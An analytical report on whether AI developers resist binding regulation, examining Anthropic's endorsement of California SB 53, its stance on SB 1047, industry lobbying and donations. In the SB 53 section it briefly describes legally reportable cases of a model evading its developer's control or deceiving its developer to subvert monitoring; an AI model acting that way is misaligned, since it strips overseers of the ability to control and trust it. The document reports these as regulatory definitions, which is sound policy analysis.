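# Anthropic's endorsement of California SB 53 and whether AI developers resist binding rules

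## What the claim about developers says and what would count against it

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first large AI developer to endorse SB 53. The California bill, now law, places safety and disclosure duties on developers of the most powerful AI systems. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million, in two equal gifts, to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation.

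Both acts are hard to reconcile with a common view of the industry, called the reluctance claim here. The claim is that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) oppose specific binding rules and will not pay for advocacy in favor of them.

A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty. A voluntary commitment is a company's safety promise, which it can change without legal penalty. The main example is the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks; Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic (2025) gave a fair reason to care about the difference: without the law, competition could tempt labs to cut back their safety work and publish less about it as their models grow more powerful. Even a company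 that adopted its framework sincerely can weaken it once a rival pulls ahead.

The closest thing to a published statement of the reluctance claim is *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong that goes through the companies' positions bill by bill. It says that all US frontier companies oppose strong regulation "to varying degrees" but are divided over weaker safety rules. Nearly a year later, *The Closing Window* (2026), a research paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, still predicted that AI companies would lobby against restraint, much as they lobby against regulation now. The paper argues that companies select leaders who believe in the upside of advanced AI, and that those leaders probably expect enormous personal rewards if development continues.

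If the claim is that every AI developer resists binding rules, one counterexample refutes it, but few people who hold it can mean that. If the claim describes a tendency, it survives an outlier, which is what Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* called Anthropic in February 2026. Some people will want to restrict the claim to strong rules, but a defender can then reclassify as weak any rule a developer endorses. (The LessWrong post's author does suspect that SB 53 is too weak to matter much, but defers to experts who are more hopeful.) The claim stays testable only if any legal duty with a penalty behind it counts as a binding rule, and how much the rule demands is treated as a separate question.

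The two halves of the claim, one about positions on bills and one about money, can also be true or false independently. A company can endorse a bill without spending money on it, or fund a pressure group without taking a public position on any particular bill. In autumn 2025, the half about money seemed very well supported. *AI companies policy advocacy* listed three new super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future reportedly had more than $100 million and the involvement of OpenAI executives, and Meta had reportedly put tens of millions into each of the other two. All three favored light regulation.

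### Who pays if developers will not

If developers never fund advocacy for binding rules, that advocacy depends on donors with no stake in the companies. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the AI industry's federal lobbying in 2025 at over $100 million and the spending of the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) at $310,000. (A 501(c)(4) is a US non-profit that may campaign on issues, need not name its donors, and may not make elections its main activity.) The comparison is somewhat unfair, since it sets a whole industry against one organization, and plenty of corporate lobbying is unrelated to safety rules. Still, a tenth of the industry figure would be more than thirty times what the non-profit spent.

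The post attributes the gap to the structure of philanthropy. The law bars most private foundations and most donor-advised funds from giving much to a 501(c)(4), and donors get no tax deduction for such gifts. Some large institutions could give but worry about their reputations, which leaves individuals as the remaining source of funding.

Money from a developer would add to total funding without fully replacing what is missing. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), from a large funder in the field, notes that money is less fungible in policy work than in other causes, because a group's funding sources affect its positioning and influence. A group that depends on a developer's money may find it awkward to campaign for a rule the developer dislikes. The line between company money and outside money is also not always clear. *Stop donating to AI safety research*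 includes an Anthropic engineer with an income of $3 million among its examples of individual donors. Brad Carson, the head of Public First Action, said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had given to the group.

### Conduct and motive

The public record is usually enough to establish whether a developer backed a binding rule, but it rarely contains direct evidence of the developer's motive.

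The claim that AI developers resist binding rules is about their conduct. Even if Anthropic endorsed SB 53 purely because it expected the law to burden its rivals more than itself, it still endorsed a binding rule, and anyone who predicted that it wouldn't was wrong. Motive matters for predicting what the company will do next, because a self-interested supporter can be expected to back the rules that suit it and fight the others.

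In *How foes become allies*, a study of three decades of US climate politics, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) divide business support for regulation into "strategic" and "sincere". A firm gives strategic support when a rule runs against its economic interests but politics has shifted against it, so it backs a moderate rule in the hope of avoiding a stricter one. Such support can turn back into opposition when the political pressure eases. A firm gives sincere support when a rule helps its profits, and that support tends to last. In one of their examples, from the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for a Europe-wide emissions rule after Germany began to require catalytic converters, so that foreign rivals would bear the cost too. A developer that already pays for extensive safety testing is in a similar position, and Anthropic's endorsement mentioned "a level playing field".

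"Sincere" here means something different from what it means in Vormedal and Meckling's work, where it covers carmakers that really wanted their rule, but not out of conviction. In this report, a sincere firm backs a rule because it believes the rule reduces serious risks, and would do so even at some expense to itself. A strategic firm backs the rule for commercial advantage or to head off something worse. Both of Vormedal and Meckling's categories therefore count as strategic, as does regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they govern.

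New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, shows what selective support can look like. According to CNBC, Governor Kathy Hochul pressed legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future supported the final law, but it also spent about $8 million against Assemblyman Alex Bores, in large part because he had pushed for the stronger version. The group did back a binding rule, and its leaders may have sincerely thought the earlier draft was bad, but self-interest would also have led them to act this way.

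### Degrees of support, and four tests

"Support for regulation" covers acts of very different weight. From weakest to strongest, they run roughly as follows.

1. Calling for regulation in general. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international oversight body for AI in 2023. He later told a Senate committee that developers should not need government approval before releasing models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation*. The two positions are compatible, which is rather the problem: the general call ruled out very little.
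2. Asking for amendments. On SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, Google registered the position "Oppose Unless Amended" and Anthropic "Support If Amended". An amendment can repair a bill or gut it, so the request means little until one reads the amendments.
3. Endorsing a named bill. Anthropic did this with SB 53, and KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* confirms that no large AI company had done so before it.
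4. Paying for advocacy, as Anthropic did with its gifts to Public First Action.
5. Accepting a rule that hurts the firm, for instance one that could keep its own best product off the market.

The order is not strict, since endorsing a burdensome bill without spending money on it is better evidence of conviction than a large gift in support of a bill that imposes little burden. Lobbying totals are especially hard to place in this order because they cover many issues. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, against $3.1 million in all of 2025, but that money also covered lobbying on Pentagon procurement, export controls and AI in health care.

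Four tests help to classify a developer's act. The simplest is whether the outcome was still open when the developer acted. Anthropic urged California to pass SB 53 while the bill was pending. Meta waited until the legislature had passed it, then described it as a step in the right direction. A developer risks little by approving a bill that late, and Vormedal and Meckling describe a bandwagon effect in which firms join a coalition because their peers already have and holding out has begun to look bad.

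Another factor is added burden, meaning what a law requires of a company beyond what it already does by choice. Anthropic acknowledged that the duties in SB 53 "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The added burden is therefore low, but it is above zero because a company that could once abandon a practice at will now faces a penalty for doing so. Losing that freedom matters more to a company that expects to be tempted to use it.

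Cost to the firm is broader and includes money given away, fines, delayed products and political enemies. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to SB 53, which lowered the financial risk of endorsing the bill. The $40 million for Public First Action is about thirteen times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025, so it is a large sum relative to the company's own political budget. But the net cost of a gift is less than its face value if it also earns the company a reputation for caution or goodwill among legislators.

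The last test is consistency across bills. It bears most directly on motive, since a strategic firm would be expected to support only the bills that suit it. *AI companies policy advocacy* reported a mixed record for Anthropic in September 2025. Anthropic opposed preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, which the other companies supported. But its policy lead, Jack Clark, had criticized the RAISE Act, and the post concluded overall that Anthropic "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency". By July 2026, when it announced its second gift, Anthropic (2026) held that "transparency alone is insufficient". Companies can change their minds for good reasons, but how much this change matters depends on how Anthropic treats actual bills that go beyond transparency.

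### How far an endorsement should move a doubter

When Anthropic announced its first gift, it wrote that the policies it was funding were not for its own benefit (Anthropic, 2026). That may be true, but a strategic firm would have written the same thing, so the statement is nearly useless as evidence.

The standard answer to this problem is the costly signal, an act that is evidence of a motive because someone without that motive would find its costs too high. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence in the 1970s and has long been used in international relations, where governments need to know which threats are bluffs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts the costs by when the signaler incurs them and whether they depend on what happens later. Sunk costs are incurred immediately and can't be recovered, as with a donation. Tied-hands costs are incurred only if the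 signaler backs down. Installment costs are fixed but come later, like years of compliance work. Reducible costs come up front, but the signaler can recover them by following through. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has applied these four mechanisms to both governments and AI companies.

Quek also ran experiments on how people respond to such signals. For three of the four mechanisms, participants found a low-cost signal no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. The exception was reducible costs, which improved credibility even when small. The experiments measured what observers believe, not what they ought to believe, but a simple calculation suggests that participants were right to distrust low-cost signals.

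Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Start from even odds, 1 to 1, that a developer is sincere. Suppose a sincere firm would endorse a bill like SB 53 with probability 90%. Suppose a strategic firm would do so with probability 60%, since the bill demands little that it does not already do and the publicity is good. Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

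1 × (0.90 / 0.60) = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%, so the endorsement moves a doubter only from 50% to 60%. Silence would have been stronger evidence. On these numbers, a sincere firm stays silent 10% of the time and a strategic firm 40% of the time, so silence would have lowered the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

The result depends mostly on the 60% figure, which is disputable. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had adopted similar safety practices, yet the Assembly committee's summary of SB 53's supporters lists no frontier developer other than Anthropic. If commercial motives produced endorsements 60% of the time, other developers would probably have endorsed the bill too. If the figure were 30%, the odds would be 3 to 1, or 75%. However, Anthropic relies on its image as the careful developer more than its rivals do, so an endorsement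 may be worth more to it.

To move a doubter much further, a firm has to do something that a strategic firm would consider against its interests. For example, a developer could back a named bill that would let a regulator delay the developer's next model, while the vote is close and competitors are lobbying against the bill. Many sincere firms would be unwilling to do that. Suppose 40% of them would, compared with 5% of strategic firms. The ratio is 8, so even odds that the firm is sincere become 8 to 1, or about 89%. A sincere firm is less likely to do this than to endorse an easy bill, but the act is much better evidence because the strength of evidence depends only on the ratio between the two rates.

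Several acts that each require little sacrifice are a poor substitute for one that requires more. If an endorsement and a donation each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying them would move even odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. But multiplying is valid only if the two acts are independent given the firm's motive, and they probably are not. A strategic firm that endorsed a bill to protect its reputation has the same reason to donate, so the donation adds little evidence.

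In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic asked that governments "ultimately have a way to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. The request concerns the right sort of rule, since it would cover the kind of models Anthropic builds. But until the company attaches the request to a particular bill, with a regulator, a threshold and a date, the statement belongs near the bottom of the ranking, with the other calls for regulation in general.

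## The fight over SB 1047 in 2024

California's first attempt at a law like SB 53 was SB 1047, a more demanding bill that State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all stated their positions on it in letters, which are good evidence of how developers react to a rule that carries penalties and might pass.

### What the bill required

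The final text, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), placed its main duties on anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) at a computing cost above $100 million. It placed the same duties on anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million. A state agency was to update the FLOP figures every year from 2027, while the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

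Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol resembled the safety frameworks that several companies already had, but the bill set out what it had to contain, including testing procedures and the conditions for a shutdown, and legally bound the developer to follow it. The public would get a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

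The bill's strictest clause prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026, have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

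If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages, or ask a court to stop a violation before it caused harm.

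### Anthropic's conditions

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. On July 23, after the Senate vote, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill "in its current form" but would if legislators made all of its proposed amendments. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result.

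Anthropic objected most to enforcement before any harm had occurred and to the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that would help define safety standards. Under the July draft, a developer's testing had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could sue a developer for large penalties if its precautions fell short, even if nothing had gone wrong.

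Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company said an agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily get the standards wrong and lock the industry into poor practices.

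Anthropic instead proposed what it called deterrence. A company that spent more than $100 million training a model would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. The state could act before harm only if the company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a substandard protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

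To defend this last part, Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent that use. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

The committee amended the bill in mid-August, giving Anthropic perhaps half of what it had asked for. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

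| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division gone, but a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and a state agency with power to set binding audit rules |
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm | Fines on developers for safety violations only after harm or in case of imminent risk; court orders still available for any violation |
| Count the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
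| Leave the protocol's content to the company | Mostly refused |
| Drop references to perjury | Adopted |
| Set a cost threshold for fine-tuned models of $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million threshold adopted |
| Delete rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Delete identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Refused; 72 hours kept |
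| Narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | Refused |

Anthropic was not solely responsible for these changes, since other companies had attacked some of the same provisions. But it engaged with the bill's text more than most critics did. In a July 1 letter published by Safe Secure AI (2024), Wiener was still hoping for "a substantive and detailed proposal" from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

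### Two letters on the same day

On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic (2024) believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign it. He was still worried that the audit rules were ambiguous and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred. However, he called the compliance burden feasible for companies like his own. He also valued the requirement that companies be honest about their protocols, since nothing then prevented them from making misleading statements about their safety tests.

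OpenAI sent Wiener its opposition letter on the same day. OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models raise questions of national security and competitiveness, which belong to the federal government, and that state laws would create a patchwork and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving state bodies responsibility for weapons risks. But the company said almost nothing about whether the safety duties were reasonable.

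The argument for federal rules is respectable, and Amodei accepted it in theory. But he doubted that Congress would act in time, because he expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years. OpenAI pointed to three federal bills it supported, and said that one would back the US AI Safety Institute, one would widen access to research resources, and one would fund education. None would have put a safety duty on OpenAI, so on this evidence, the company preferred to have no binding rule in the near term.

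Google's objection was that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) also quotes Google as claiming that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. (A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a very similar complaint to Meta.)

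Meta, which releases its Llama models openly so that anyone can modify them, objected more specifically to "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might have to answer for what other people did with their technology, GovTech reported. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, also criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic had made much the same point about standards in July but drew a different conclusion.

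Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote on August 2 that the bill would hurt startups, expose their executives to perjury charges, favor closed models over open ones and violate the US Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. Some of these objections were out of date within weeks, because the amendments removed the perjury clause and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. The firm also argued that the $100 million threshold would catch startups, noting that many had raised more than that from investors. This argument was weak from the start, because the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model.

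Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training large models, broke with the rest. In late August he wrote on X that it was a tough decision but that California should probably pass the bill, since he had long favored regulating AI like any other technology that could endanger the public. The statement was personal and carried little risk for him, but it was still support for a named bill from the head of an AI developer.

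The amendments did little to soften the opposition. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published a coalition letter of August 23 complaining that they did not address "the vast majority of the bill's core concerns". House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still saw "substantial problems". The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Anthropic had hoped that a narrower bill would attract wider support, but "no" votes in the Senate rose from one in an earlier vote to nine. However, legislators never voted on Anthropic's full proposal, and there were months of lobbying between the two Senate votes.

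### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His main complaint was that it covered models based on their cost and computing power instead of their risk. Newsom (2024) warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data.

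Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He also did not raise Anthropic's remaining concerns about audits and court orders. His stated reasons would have applied equally to the version Anthropic had asked for, which used the same thresholds. It is hard to know how seriously to take those reasons, since a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by training compute.

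### Did Anthropic repair the bill or weaken it?

Many supporters of the bill were angry with Anthropic. The Nation (2024) quotes a Vox report calling the company's attempt to water down the bill "a major disappointment to safety-focused groups". It also quotes a researcher at a leading company who described safety colleagues there as "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Wiener's team liked most of Anthropic's proposals, but he was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred.

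His reluctance was reasonable. Liability after the fact works well when a company can pay for the damage it causes, but no company could fully compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack. A developer that expects to go bankrupt either way has less reason to prevent the worst outcomes than slightly smaller ones. Anthropic answered that regulators in a young field will often require the wrong precautions, and its experience with its own policy supports this. But that is a better argument for flexible standards than for waiting until a catastrophe to impose a fine.

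Some of the deletions, such as removing the pricing rules, did not reduce safety. The limits on fines, which Anthropic had asked for, did weaken the bill. Anthropic had warned in July that partial changes might not win its support, and most of its complaints in August were already on its July list, so it is a stretch to say that it later changed its conditions for support. By August it was also telling the governor that companies could tolerate the bill, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

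Timing is the easiest of the four tests to apply. Anthropic wrote both letters while the outcome was open, and Newsom's spokesperson had told the Los Angeles Times (2024) only that the governor would evaluate the bill "on its merits". Even after the amendments, the bill would also have added a substantial burden, because it exposed companies to audits under state rules and to court orders, which a voluntary framework doesn't do.

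Anthropic gave up little by sending its August letter, which stopped short of an endorsement. The letter did put it at odds with one of two major investors, Google and Amazon, which had together invested $6 billion in the company, according to The Nation. Anthropic may also have stood to benefit commercially, because liability for misuse by others would weigh most heavily on Meta, which cannot control copies of a model once it has released them, and much less on Anthropic, which keeps its models on servers it controls. Anthropic may have proposed the rule because it thought it was right, but a firm in its position acting strategically would also have favored it.

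Comparing Anthropic's positions over time is the most informative test here. Amodei warned in August 2024 that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Anthropic was therefore returning to an old position when it said in 2026 that transparency was not enough. Amodei also wrote that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. Anthropic's 2026 request for a power to block dangerous models fits that timetable, but such a power is a form of enforcement before harm occurs, which Anthropic had fought in July 2024.

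Anthropic's conduct in 2024 is only weak evidence against the claim that developers resist binding rules. It opposed the strong version of the bill and gave the weaker one qualified approval, which was less support than Musk gave. Unlike the other large developers, though, Anthropic named the terms on which it would accept a law and moved towards support when legislators met some of them.

### The working group

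After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group, a panel of academics and industry experts, to recommend an approach to frontier AI. Anthropic later summed up the panel's principle as "trust but verify," meaning that the state lets developers design their own safety measures but requires them to disclose enough for outsiders to check their claims. Wiener built SB 53 on that principle, which Anthropic contrasted with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

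The principle is close to the first two parts of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, under which companies would write their own protocols and the state would mainly police their honesty. Disclosure rules alone do not provide the third part, shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic then called the core of its plan.

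## What SB 53 requires and how tightly it binds

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned the working group's principle into law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach as "very light-touch". How much Anthropic's endorsement counts against the claim that AI developers resist binding rules therefore depends on what the law requires companies to do.

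### Who the law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) count towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the serious duties apply only to large frontier developers.

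Under the revenue test, a well-funded startup with a very powerful model and few customers would have to publish only basic facts about the model, with no account of its risks. Three trade groups made this objection while the bill was pending, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation.

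The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
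- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

### The duties

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The framework must also cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that one of them gets around human oversight. But the act sets no standard for any of this. The committee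 wrote that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so even a framework with very weak safeguards could comply.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to list only a few facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that companies already publish alongside a new model, satisfies the requirement.

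Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for models they use only internally, but large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office in writing that it has chosen another "reasonable schedule."

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

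1. someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

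The whistleblower provisions prohibit frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report violations of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations. A covered employee can sue, and if the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates.

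Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

### Who enforces it, and what a violation costs

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under the act for failing to do so, so the reporting requirement is barely a binding rule for them in the sense used here.

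The act gives the state no power to delay a release or order stronger safeguards. It also creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, as Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* states.

The trade groups called a $1 million fine "excessive" for what might be a paperwork error. For the companies that have to pay it, the sum is tiny. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year:

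$9 billion / 8,760 hours ≈ $1.03 million per hour

The maximum fine for a single violation was therefore about 0.011% of Anthropic's annual revenue, or 58 minutes' worth. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, it is 0.2%, or about 17 and a half hours' worth.

A developer tempted to break its own framework would weigh the fine against the cost of complying. Suppose a promised safety test would delay a launch by a day. Anthropic's revenue of $9 billion a year came to about $25 million a day, so if the delay cost it more than about 4% of one day's revenue, skipping the test and paying the maximum fine would be cheaper. This comparison leaves out the cost of a public lawsuit, which could easily exceed the fine. It also assumes that the attorney general finds out and that one skipped test counts as one violation. The act doesn't define how to count violations, so a court might allow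 several fines for one course of conduct.

### What legislators cut before Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, three days after legislators substantially rewrote it. The Assembly committee, which had approved an earlier version 10 to 0, listed the changes made since that vote.

| Provision | Earlier version | Text of September 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
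| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Broader categories | Some categories limited to events that cause actual harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changes to the law's scope | Attorney general could make them by regulation | Department of Technology can only recommend them to legislators |
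| Risk assessments for internal models | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
| False statements | Prohibited | Prohibited, with an exemption for good faith |

Legislators dropped an audit duty that the committee noted was in line with the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The act also excludes contractors from its protections, so an outside tester whom a company hires to attack its models has no protection under the act for reporting what the tests reveal.

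The committee's analysis doesn't date each cut, but the September 5 text includes all of them, so none came after the endorsement. A floor analysis by the California Legislature also attributes the act's name and its framework for large developers to amendments made that day. Anthropic therefore endorsed the weakened bill, and its support doesn't show that it would have accepted audits or a $10 million penalty.

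The committee wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns" and listed business and trade groups as the opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Neither links a particular cut to Anthropic.

There is some circumstantial evidence both for and against Anthropic having had a part in the cuts. In 2024 it had asked legislators to exclude contractors from SB 1047's whistleblower protections and to allow 15 days for incident reports, and SB 53 does both. The 15-day limit was not a late concession, because the trade groups said they had complained about it in a letter of July 12. But Anthropic also used its endorsement to ask for more detailed disclosure of safety tests and for regulators who could update the rules, which is roughly the kind of power the attorney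 general had just lost. Private lobbying often leaves no public trace, so the lack of a record is only modest evidence that Anthropic was not involved.

Some senators opposed the final bill despite the concessions. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, but it approved the final text 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The added burden for Anthropic

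Anthropic's claim that the bill would formalize existing practice is largely true of the two main disclosure duties and less true of the others.

| Duty | Before the law | What the law adds for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, published since 2023 | A fine for not following the framework, and published reasons for changing it |
| Transparency report | System cards for new models | Very little, since a system card counts |
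| Internal-use summaries | No state reporting channel | Regular confidential summaries |
| Incident reports | No state reporting channel | Mandatory reports for a narrow set of events |
| Whistleblower protection | General California labor law | An anonymous channel with set procedures, and a stronger position for employees in court |
| Ban on false statements | Mostly a matter of reputation | A fine for misleading statements about risk or compliance |

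None of these duties looks expensive for a company of Anthropic's size. The summaries take some staff time, and the framework duty mainly requires a document that Anthropic already knew how to write. SB 53 adds very little burden compared with SB 1047's audits, court orders and larger fines.

The act's findings support a more generous reading. In them, the Legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but says that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". If so, the companies that disclose the least will have to change their practices the most to comply.

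How much Anthropic gave up by accepting penalties for broken promises depends on which promises the law covers.

### Two safety policies and the February 2026 rewrite

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control involving AI systems. It defines tiers of model capability and explains how Anthropic tests for them and responds.

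Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside the framework. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company said that the framework would cover compliance with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and describe what Anthropic thought best practice should be, including where that went beyond the law.

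Having two documents is defensible. If every promise in a policy carries a possible fine, company lawyers will want fewer and vaguer promises, and a separate voluntary policy can be more ambitious. But having both also lets the company choose which promises become binding, and Anthropic may well leave out its most demanding ones.

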